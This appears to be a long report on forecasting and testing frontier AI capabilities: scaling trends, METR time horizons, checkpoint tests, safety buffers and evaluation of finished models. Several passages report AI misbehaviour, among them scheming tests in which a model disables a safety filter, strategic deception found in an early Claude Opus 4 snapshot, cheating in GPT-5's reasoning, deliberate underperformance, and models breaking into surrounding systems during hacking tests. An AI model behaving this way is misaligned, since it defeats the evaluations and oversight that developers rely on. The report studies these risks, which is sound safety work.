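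The researchers fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On maths, newer models kept scoring above it. The researchers compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so the results are good evidence that a boundary can stay stable for a while, but they do not show that it can be extended to a model larger than all the others. The benchmarks also tested only exam questions and instruction-following, not hacking or laboratory work.

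### The time-horizon trend

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure agents on longer work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR introduced the measure, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It gives each task to the model six times, then fits a curve:

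chance of success = σ(β · (log H − log t))

t is the human time for the task, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the chance is 50%. The horizon has nothing to do with how long the model itself works, and models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can do. Nor does it mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

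Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which makes them easy to extrapolate. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, after m months it is H₀ · 2^(m/T). In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extrapolating that trend 20 months, to November 2026, gives a horizon of 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours.

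*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of 3.6 months. A forecast based on the earlier seven-month doubling time would have been too low by a factor of almost four in less than two years.

But the same data allowed other forecasts. METR's original analysis also gave a doubling time of 118 days for models released since 2024. In January 2026 METR updated its tasks and published three doubling times, each for a different starting year. The table extends all of these, and METR's latest rate, to November 2026.

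| Starting point | Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 7 months (models since 2019) | 7 hours |
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 118 days (models since 2024) | 36 hours |
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 3.6 months (METR's estimate of November 2026) | 47 hours |
| 5 hours 20 minutes, November 2025 | 196 days (models since 2019) | 19 hours |
| 5 hours 20 minutes, November 2025 | 131 days (models since 2023) | 36 hours |
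| 5 hours 20 minutes, November 2025 | 89 days (models since 2024) | 89 hours |

The 47-hour figure is not a forecast, because it uses a rate that nobody knew in March 2025. It can be higher than the measured 27 hours because METR fitted the new rate to many models on changed tasks, and that trend need not pass through the old one-hour estimate. Going from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months is a doubling every 4.2 months.

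The last three forecasts are for only a year ahead, yet the highest is more than four times the lowest. All of them start from Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR could only narrow to between 2.8 and 12.2 hours. A forecaster would have had to choose among them without knowing whether the recent acceleration would last.

### How much the tasks matter

METR's choice of tasks affects the trend as well as individual results. The January 2026 update increased the set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, even though both estimates cover the same period and mostly the same models. Over twenty months, the older rate implies about 13-fold growth and the newer one about 25-fold.

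METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set. The November 2026 results use newer and harder tasks, so comparing them with the forecasts above partly compares different tests.

Independent reanalyses have found that the growth rate is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that people had failed to finish. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong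 too, and the published data are not enough to check this. An error in the horizons matters to a company whose threshold is a specific level of ability, even if the growth rate is right.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and 2025, so some of the rapid growth in their horizons in those years may be due more to the tasks than to the models.

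The trend could also bend upwards. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that most very long software projects consist of shorter pieces that a team can work on in parallel. A model that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra doubts this will work completely, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly may itself take two months.

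Cotra's own forecast shows how hard it is to know when to abandon a trend. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median estimate for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours. METR's measurement of up to 27 hours in November is far closer to the first forecast than to the revised one. The comparison is imperfect because of the newer tasks, and Cotra had warned that METR might struggle to build tasks hard enough to measure the best models.

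### From benchmark tasks to real work

Even if the extrapolation is right about METR's tasks, it may mislead a company about what a model can do elsewhere, because the tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can usually check the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Converting one kind of score into another adds error, and some of the staff's requests may have been impossible for anyone, but these effects would have to be very large to close the gap.

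Other tests on real work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the institute's standard for employees. The six included the two top models on Epoch AI's index of general capability, so even a perfect forecast of that index would not have shown how well they would do as staff. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees found none of the resulting evaluations useful.

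A likely reason, according to the same article, is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer at once and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Dangerous capabilities probably include both kinds of task. An attempt to break into a computer quickly succeeds or fails, so the software trend may be a reasonable guide to hacking. Laboratory work with a pathogen can take weeks to succeed or fail, and a model cannot practise it millions of times, so coding progress is a much less reliable guide to how well a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

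### What a forecast before pretraining leaves out

Scaling laws for pretraining do not account for the gains from tools, from longer computation before the model answers, or from post-training methods that the company may not have invented yet.

In their 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues tried to express such gains in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. With a technique that has a gain of 5, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP performs as well as one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP without it. Most of the techniques they reviewed, which included tool use, better prompting and choosing the best of several answers, had a gain of more than 5 on the relevant benchmark, and some had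 more than 20. Any extra training a technique needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

Those estimates came from the models of the time, and later post-training has had much larger effects on some skills. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters, using data from 2022 to 2026. Over that period, it rose from 3% to 94% on hard maths problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear lead. A forecast of a future model's maths score could therefore have been wrong by 91 points even if the model's size was known exactly. Pretrained models were already close to the best attainable score on knowledge tests but far below it on maths and on following instructions, which suggests that forecasts from pretraining will be more reliable for knowledge than for other abilities.

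The software around a model, which developers call scaffolding, can also make a large difference to its score. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their simple agent, while the best public agent using the same model scored 62.2%. But when METR moved its tests to different evaluation software, the changes in its results for two models were small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164.

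More computation at answer time often means more attempts. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that Cotra counted as longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved four on all six tries and fourteen at least once. Retrying helps most when the user can easily recognise a success, as an attacker trying to get into a system usually can. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, which a forecast of its average score would not show.

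AI may also speed up the research that goes into the next model. In a pilot experiment reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training program run faster with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a single task that suited AI well, so the result does not mean that research as a whole went 1.8 times faster.

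METR's estimate for a whole company was similar. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR thinks AI itself probably caused much of the speedup but cited no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine the case properly.

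An acceleration of this size would make most long-range forecasts badly wrong. At a steady doubling time of seven months, time horizons grow by a factor of 3.3 in a year. If progress is twice as fast, they grow by a factor of almost 11. METR's estimated speedup of 1.3 to 3 times gives a factor of about 5 to 35. These figures assume that time horizons speed up as much as the benchmark index METR used, which may not be true, but they show roughly how quickly uncertainty about the pace compounds.

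Whether the acceleration will continue is disputed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent AI researchers from speeding up progress much. Davidson still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later, and attributes part of the recent gain to reinforcement learning, which made improvements easier to find regardless of who was looking for them. If that part of the gain was a one-off, forecasters who extend the latest rate will overestimate future progress.

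These omissions mostly make the pretraining forecast too low, because extra tools, training and attempts usually make a model more capable. A cautious company could treat the forecast as a lower estimate and add a margin. The margin is hard to choose, because a factor of 5 in compute would have been too much for some knowledge tests and far too little for maths.

### Precursor tests

A company can test today's models for lesser abilities that should appear before the ones it wants to forecast, instead of extrapolating a score. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet justify relying on that order. Apollo Research has checked how well one set of such tests worked.

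In May 2024 Apollo Research built precursor tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. The tests covered a model's ability to reason about itself and to keep track of what people know, both of which a scheming model would seem to need. In one task testing the first ability, the model had to write an email containing a word that a safety filter was blocking, so it had to notice the filter and disable it. In a task testing the second, the model had to order supplies for a gender reveal party without letting the user find out the baby's sex from a doctor's email. Each task had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints at each harder level.

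In December 2024 Apollo Research published tests of scheming itself, in which models found that their assigned goal conflicted with what their developers wanted. Apollo then ran 22 models on both the earlier tests and the new ones, with 100 runs of each test per model, to check whether the earlier tests would have given a warning. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports the results.

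The precursor scores explained little of the variation in the scheming scores. The easy precursor tasks were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. Many capable models scored zero on the hard precursor tasks because they missed one unusual insight, such as suspecting that something was altering their output. Some of these models did better on the hard scheming tests, so a warning based on the precursor tasks would have come after the capability it was meant to predict.

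Apollo Research also paired ten possible alarm levels for the precursor tests with ten possible thresholds for the scheming tests at each difficulty. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that hardly any model could reach it. At more useful thresholds, models passed the scheming threshold without setting off the alarm. Apollo Research considered the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions, even though it chose the levels with hindsight.

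General ability was a poor substitute. It accounted for about two thirds of the differences between models on the precursor tests (a correlation of 0.82) but only about a sixth on the scheming tests (a correlation of 0.41, which was not statistically significant). Part of the reason may be that scheming depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and training can change a model's tendencies without much affecting its abilities.

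This was a small study of one set of tests, and precursors for more technical skills may work better. For example, a model that cannot find a known flaw in a program is unlikely to discover new ones in well-defended systems. Apollo Research recommends measuring the dangerous ability directly wherever possible, but a company cannot do this before it has trained the model.

Rare behaviour is also difficult to forecast, because a test of a few thousand requests will probably miss something dangerous that a model does once in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce a bad behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry, even when the chance was tiny. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added requests, so they could extrapolate it to up to a thousand times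 as many requests as they had tested. But the method needs an existing model whose probabilities researchers can measure. Before training, they could apply it only to an older model, and post-training may change the probabilities a great deal.

### How expert forecasts have fared

Experts can consider information that fitted curves leave out, such as rumours of a new training method. Their record is mixed, and they have both overestimated and underestimated capabilities.

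In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their median forecast was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, instead overestimated progress on programming. It predicted that the best agents would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August 2025, but the leading score that month was about 75%, according to a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Yet Mowshowitz considers METR's findings at Anthropic several months ahead of the same scenario's timeline for the speed-up of AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom many consider well informed on the subject, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

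Forecasts of weapons-related skills are rarer, and the best-known one was wrong by years. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reported that most of the experts did not expect this before 2030. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and tests with the biosecurity group SecureBio found that it already matched the virologists.

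## Testing checkpoints while a model is being trained

A developer that doubts its forecast can start the run, test checkpoints, and stop if one reaches a warning level chosen in advance. This lets it measure the model it is worried about, at the planned size and on the planned data, while much of the compute is still unused. The approach works only if the dangerous ability grows slowly enough for the developer to notice, and if a partly trained model is a fair guide to the finished one.

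### From a saved copy to a decision

It makes sense for a developer to space tests by multiples of compute instead of by days, because abilities tend to grow with the logarithm of compute. Doubling compute from 5 units to 10 matters about as much as doubling it from 50 to 100. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, promised a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. It planned to track effective compute through measured performance, such as the loss on a fixed set of text. If a new training recipe is three times as efficient as the old one, the new model catches up with its predecessor after a third of the compute, so the tests have to start that much earlier.

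Researchers then tune a copy of the checkpoint so that it can act as an agent. A raw pretrained model only continues text, so given a hacking exercise, it may write another exercise instead of solving it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required at least basic finetuning so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and rarely refuses. Refusals matter because a model that declines a question about pathogens gets the same zero as one that doesn't know the answer. OpenAI planned in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to test versions without safeguards that it had finetuned for a particular kind of misuse, to approximate the worst case it knew of.

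The first tests can use few resources. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes "leading indicators" that developers can follow throughout a run, such as automated benchmarks and the model's prediction error on scientific text. Nobody can reliably tell what real-world ability a gain on these indicators represents, but a sharp break from the pattern of earlier generations is a reason to investigate. An unexpectedly low score is also a reason, since the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

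If the quick tests raise concern, the developer runs slower ones. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take a few days. Tests of specific skills that experts see as barriers to serious harm, such as laboratory troubleshooting, take from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. They take longer if the first findings are worrying or the developer has to consult more experts.

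Under its 2023 policy, if a checkpoint test gave a warning, Anthropic would continue training only if it already had the safeguards for the next level of capability. Otherwise, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write a better test and resume. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would immediately lock down the weights, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

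### Setting the safety buffer

The warning level has to be lower than the capability threshold, because the model keeps improving until the next result comes in. The gap between the two is the safety buffer.

In a 100-day run that uses the same amount of compute every day, a company might test the model on day 5 and again each time total compute has quadrupled, on days 20 and 80. Each test takes 10 days, and training continues in the meantime.

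| Test | Result | Next result | Growth in compute from this test to the next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Day 15 | Day 30 | 6 times (2.6 doublings) |
| Day 20 | Day 30 | Day 90 | 4.5 times (2.2 doublings) |
| Day 80 | Day 90 | None before the run ends on day 100 | 1.25 times (0.3 doublings) by day 100 |

Suppose the model scores just below the warning level on day 20. The company sees the result on day 30, finds no reason to stop, and gets no new result until day 90. By then the model has had 4.5 times as much compute as on day 20, or about 2.2 doublings. The warning level must therefore be below the threshold by at least the progress expected from 2.2 doublings of compute. With a smaller buffer, the model could cross the threshold weeks before anybody knew.

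More generally, if the company tests on day t and again when compute has grown by a factor k, and results take d days, compute grows between the first test and the second result by a factor of

k + d/t

The delay matters most early in the run, when t is small. After the day-5 test the factor is 4 + 10/5, or 6. A company can ignore that line of the table if it is sure that a model with 5 days of training is nowhere near dangerous. Otherwise it needs a sixfold buffer, the size Anthropic aimed for in 2023. Anthropic made its buffer larger than its fourfold test interval so that training could safely continue during the tests.

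Pausing the run for each test would reduce the 4.5-fold increase in compute to 4-fold, but would stop training for 30 days in total. Adding one test on day 40 is cheaper. The longest wait after the day-20 test then ends on day 50, when the run has used 2.5 times as much compute as it had by day 20. The wait after the day-40 test ends on day 90, at 2.25 times the compute used by day 40. The extra test reduces the buffer from 2.2 doublings to 1.3.

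These buffers are measured in compute, while the tests produce scores, so the company has to convert one into the other. Suppose the threshold is completing a ten-step cyberattack half the time. A model at that threshold must succeed at each step about 93% of the time, or at odds of roughly 14 to 1. The warning level depends on how fast those odds improve.

| Each doubling of compute multiplies the odds at each step by | Warning level for the whole attack, 2.2 doublings below the threshold |
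|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.3% |

In the last row, the company would have to stop the run because of an attack that works three times in a thousand attempts, which a test with a few hundred attempts might well miss. The buffer is therefore only as reliable as the company's forecast of how quickly the ability will grow. Testing earlier checkpoints helps, because two or three measurements of the model itself are better than a guess based on its predecessors. But if the ability jumps at a certain loss, as some researchers think happens, no buffer of this kind is certain to be large enough.

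The buffer must also allow for later training. If post-training is expected to improve the model as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, and the tested copy has had none of that benefit, the 4.5-fold buffer must be multiplied by five to give 22.5, or about 4.5 doublings. Anthropic built part of this margin into its definition of danger by counting a model as having reached the next level if extra post-training costing less than 1% of the whole training run could get it there.

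### What replaced the fixed intervals

In its 2023 draft, OpenAI chose a shorter interval than Anthropic. It wanted to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or algorithms had advanced significantly. In the worked example, that would mean five tests, on days 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. Neither company kept its interval, largely because the tests are hard to run.

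Anthropic changed its policy first. Since 2023 it had also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from finetuning and better tools. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter cycle had forced teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to justify a precise figure. As the worked example shows, the compute that accumulates while testers wait is easy to calculate, but nobody knows how much ability it will add.

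Anthropic still used the fourfold interval in 2025, but it also asked testers to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, a designated officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. A simpler rule applied if an existing model needed stronger security than Anthropic could immediately provide. The company would then compare any model in pretraining with the existing one and pause the new run as soon as the two were equally capable. This comparison requires no separate test of whether the new model is dangerous.

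By July 2026, Anthropic had dropped the testing interval. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with extra analyses when it deploys a model that is significantly more capable or risky than those it has already covered. The reports are only required to cover models that the company has released or is using internally, so they need not cover a checkpoint that is not yet in use.

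OpenAI had dropped its testing interval by April 2025. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would pick "an appropriate checkpoint" to test if its forecasts and threat analysis suggested that a model could pose a severe risk before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework after early tests of Astra.

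Under the 2025 rule, the forecast determines whether OpenAI has to test a checkpoint at all, yet checkpoint tests are most valuable when the forecast is wrong. If OpenAI mistakenly expected a harmless model, the rule would not require it to test the checkpoints. Testing at fixed intervals avoids this problem, though it leads to some pointless tests. A reasonable compromise would be to use cheap automated tests on every large training run and let the forecast decide only how soon to begin the expensive ones.

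### Tests of snapshots in practice

Developers test unfinished versions of their models, which they often call snapshots, though most published examples come from late in development. In February 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet described tests of six snapshots, from an early version with minimal finetuning to the released model. Some did better on questions related to weapons and others on hacking or autonomous work, so testing only one could have missed the best performance in some area.

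OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, from January 2025, shows how a company may have to rely on tests of an older snapshot. Red-teamers, who look for harmful uses of a model, and participants in two persuasion tests worked with a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI then made small improvements in post-training. It judged that the earlier results still applied, and ran the other tests on the final model.

Testing snapshots can also expose a fault while there is time to correct it. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for scheming and found so much strategic deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. The tests measured the model's tendencies, which are easier to change late in training than its abilities. Still, a company that waited until launch week to run such tests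 would have had far less time to respond.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model that will be released or one very similar to it. Some developers are trying to test a nearby snapshot thoroughly and then use automated measures to check that later changes stay within acceptable bounds. The forum considers these techniques "not yet reliable" and says that developers therefore make conservative assumptions about how much a model might still change. This problem is much bigger between day 20 of pretraining and a finished agent than between two late snapshots.

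The forum wants early tests mainly for risks that can arise before release. A novice usually can't misuse a model without access to it, so the developer can examine that risk closer to release. But a model that can act on its own could cause harm inside the company, one that is good at deception could undermine the tests, and a sophisticated attacker could steal the weights during training. Early testing also matters more when capabilities increase in large jumps than in small, planned steps, which are less likely to produce surprises.

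### Why a checkpoint performs worse than the finished model

Developers usually let the parameters change a lot early in pretraining and then reduce the changes towards the end, which makes the loss fall noticeably. Part of the gap arises because a checkpoint from the middle of a run has not had this last stage. While working on Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues found that losses measured partway through long runs made shorter runs look worse than they were. A developer can partly correct for this by giving a copy of the checkpoint its own short final stage and testing the result.

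The missing post-training matters more, because a company that tunes a checkpoint for a few days will not get the results that its full post-training team gets in months. In 2023, Anthropic expected this problem and considered adjusting the difficulty of tests for unfinished models. At high levels of risk, it thought it might have to give checkpoints the full finetuning, even in the middle of a run. That would make the tests more accurate but also slower and more expensive, and slower tests need a larger buffer.

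RL can raise some skills quickly after pretraining. OpenAI's 2025 framework said that advances in reasoning had allowed the company to unlock new capabilities with less training, and so to release better models more often. A testing rule based on raw compute can miss these gains. If RL uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, the total grows by only 10%. Even if RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the total only doubles, so a rule that requires a new test each time compute quadruples would not call for one.

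In 2025 Anthropic still had no measure of how much finetuning and similar improvements added to a model's capabilities, so it called for new tests after six months of them. Six months is a long time at the current pace of AI development, and a set gain during RL on a benchmark that takes little compute might be a better trigger. Checkpoints from RL are also easier to test than those from pretraining, because they can already follow instructions and use tools. The results are still only a lower bound on the model's abilities. OpenAI treats any single attempt to bring out those abilities this way, since users may later find better prompts and software.

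All these effects mean that a checkpoint's score tends to understate what the finished model will be able to do. A checkpoint that reaches the warning level is therefore strong evidence that the finished model will be dangerous, unless the test was badly designed. A score far below that level is weaker evidence of safety, particularly for skills such as hacking, which RL improves a lot. Post-training adds less to knowledge, so a low score on a knowledge test is more reassuring.

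### Delays and money already spent

Testing takes time, and training may continue in the meantime. In 2025 Anthropic wanted to finish its tests and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. If results took 30 days in the worked example, the company would learn what the model could do on day 80 only on day 110, after pretraining had ended. The results could still affect post-training and release, but they would come too late to stop the pretraining run.

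Stopping also becomes less attractive as the run goes on, partly for sound reasons. Suppose the whole run costs $100 million and the company expects the finished model to be worth $130 million, after allowing for its risks. Before day 1, a warning that lowers this value by $50 million is enough to justify canceling the project, since the model would cost $100 million and be worth only $80 million. By day 90 only $10 million is left to spend, so a warning would have to lower the value by more than $120 million to justify stopping.

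This reasoning is correct only if the company has counted the harm to everybody. If the $130 million covers only the company's own profits and legal risks, the company will be tempted to finish a model that outsiders would want it to abandon, because finishing costs little.

People may also continue a project for a less rational reason, the sunk cost fallacy, in which they keep going because of what they have already spent. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that was developing a plane that ordinary radar could not detect, while a rival was already selling a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 85% chose to spend the last million dollars on it. When nothing had been spent yet, only 17% chose to spend a million dollars on the same plane. The participants were answering a hypothetical question,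 whereas a real company has shareholders, a launch date and a team that has worked on the model for months.

A pause usually costs much less than the sum already spent, because the company keeps the checkpoint and can resume once its safeguards are ready. At $1 million a day, a 10-day pause in the example costs $10 million in machine time if the computers sit idle, and less if they can do other work. Delaying the release may cost the company more than that. It helps to treat the decision as one about the next ten days, because the fear of throwing away $90 million is usually unfounded.

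Companies can also prepare for that moment. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, and in 2025 it added a promise to warn staff that pauses might happen. OpenAI planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how well its procedures would work under business pressure. The Frontier Model Forum says most developers keep the people who test a model separate from those who build it, and recommends giving named decision-makers the authority to stop training. Writing down the warning level before the run begins is probably the most useful of these precautions, because it makes it much harder for anyone to argue on day 90 that the 6% limit was never serious.

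### Training a smaller model first

The alternative is for the company to first train a smaller model with, say, a quarter of the planned compute, give it full post-training, and test it properly before deciding whether to start the large run. Unlike the small trial runs that developers use to fit scaling laws, this produces a finished model that can work as an agent.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leading companies, requires a separate justification for each increase in scale. The developer tests its best model and measures how performance on dangerous tasks changes with compute and with the effort put into drawing out the model's capabilities. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument based on evidence, that the next increase will not cross a threshold for which the developer lacks safeguards. The safety case must state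 how large an increase would be safe. An outside organisation reviews it, and the developer must stop training at the approved limit. The template is a draft with blanks for the thresholds, so it shows how such a system could work but provides no evidence that one has worked.

Training in stages is less expensive than it may seem. If each model uses k times the compute of the one before, all the earlier models together use at most 1/(k − 1) of the final run's compute. With fourfold steps, that is up to a third, or about 33 days of compute for the 100-day run. With twofold steps, it is up to as much as the final run. The company can also sell the smaller models, and it may already have one from its previous generation. The bigger drawback is time, since the stages have to run one after another if each is to inform the next.

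A checkpoint costs almost nothing by comparison, because the company has to train through that point anyway. It can also be about as good as a smaller finished model that uses the same compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 2.03 both for a 70-billion-parameter model a fifth of the way through its 1.4 trillion tokens and for a finished 31-billion-parameter model trained on 626 billion tokens. In practice, the checkpoint would do somewhat worse, because it lacks the final stage of pretraining.

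| | Stopping partway | Smaller model first |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | An unfinished copy of the planned model | A finished but weaker model |
| Extra compute | Little beyond tuning and testing | Up to a third of the large run, with fourfold steps |
| Effects of full post-training | Mostly unknown | Measured on the smaller model |
| Abilities that appear only at full size | Visible if they appear before the last test | Not visible |
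| If the result is bad | The large model's weights already exist and need protection | The large run never starts |

The smaller model gives better evidence about agents than the checkpoint does, because the developer can see how much RL and good software add to it. Testing the smaller model is also safer if the main worry is theft or a model that acts on its own, because the developer sees a bad result before the large model exists. The large run is easier to call off at that point, since nobody has spent money on it yet. The checkpoint is the better guide to anything that depends on the model's size or on new training data.

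A cautious company would test both a smaller finished model and checkpoints of the large one. If the smaller model used a quarter of the large run's compute, the company would have to predict the effect of only two more doublings in pretraining, and it would estimate the gains from post-training using one of its own recent models. It could then test checkpoints to see whether the large run was following that prediction, and stop early if it was not.

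## What tests of the finished model show, and what can go wrong before them

Once post-training ends, a developer no longer has to estimate how much it will add to the model's capabilities. Testers can give the finished model the tasks and tools that customers or attackers would give it, which provides much better evidence than testing a checkpoint or a smaller model. But the tests can still miss a dangerous ability, and the model can do harm inside the company before testing is finished.

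### What a developer can learn from a finished model

As with checkpoints, developers often test a finished model with some of its safeguards switched off, to see roughly what an attacker could do with it. They can then switch the safeguards back on and measure how much of the danger remains. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that a model could become more than 100 times less likely to break into surrounding computer systems during a hacking test when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Nobody could have measured this reduction before training, because there was no model to test with the safeguards.

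A developer's testers have advantages over most attackers, since they can remove the model's refusals and train it further. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests could in principle establish whether people can misuse a current model, provided the testers are better than the attackers at finding its dangerous uses. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a state with a large budget and its own specialists. If the weights leak, the testers lose most of their advantage, because attackers can then retrain the model too.

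Outsiders can also examine a finished model, as METR did with GPT-5 in 2025, before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating, but also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

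Outside testers depend on the company for access and often for permission to publish. When METR assessed the speed of Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR had secured the right to tell readers when redactions affected its findings.

A developer can also release a model in steps, starting with a few customers and then widening or withdrawing access depending on what happens. A company that decides not to train a model can change its mind too, but it will have much less new evidence to base that on.

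### A restricted release

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos. Willison (2026) recalls in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that one ability Anthropic discussed at the time was turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Willison considers a model that can do this much more dangerous than one that can only find flaws.

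A benchmark published the following month supports the concern. ExploitGym, built by academic researchers with feedback from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, consists of 898 tasks in which the model has to turn a real flaw in widely used software into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them, or about 17%. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54, while every other combination of model and agent software solved fewer than 15. These scores show that Mythos was unusually good at producing attacks, but the paper came out after Anthropic's decision, so they aren't evidence of what the decision was based on.

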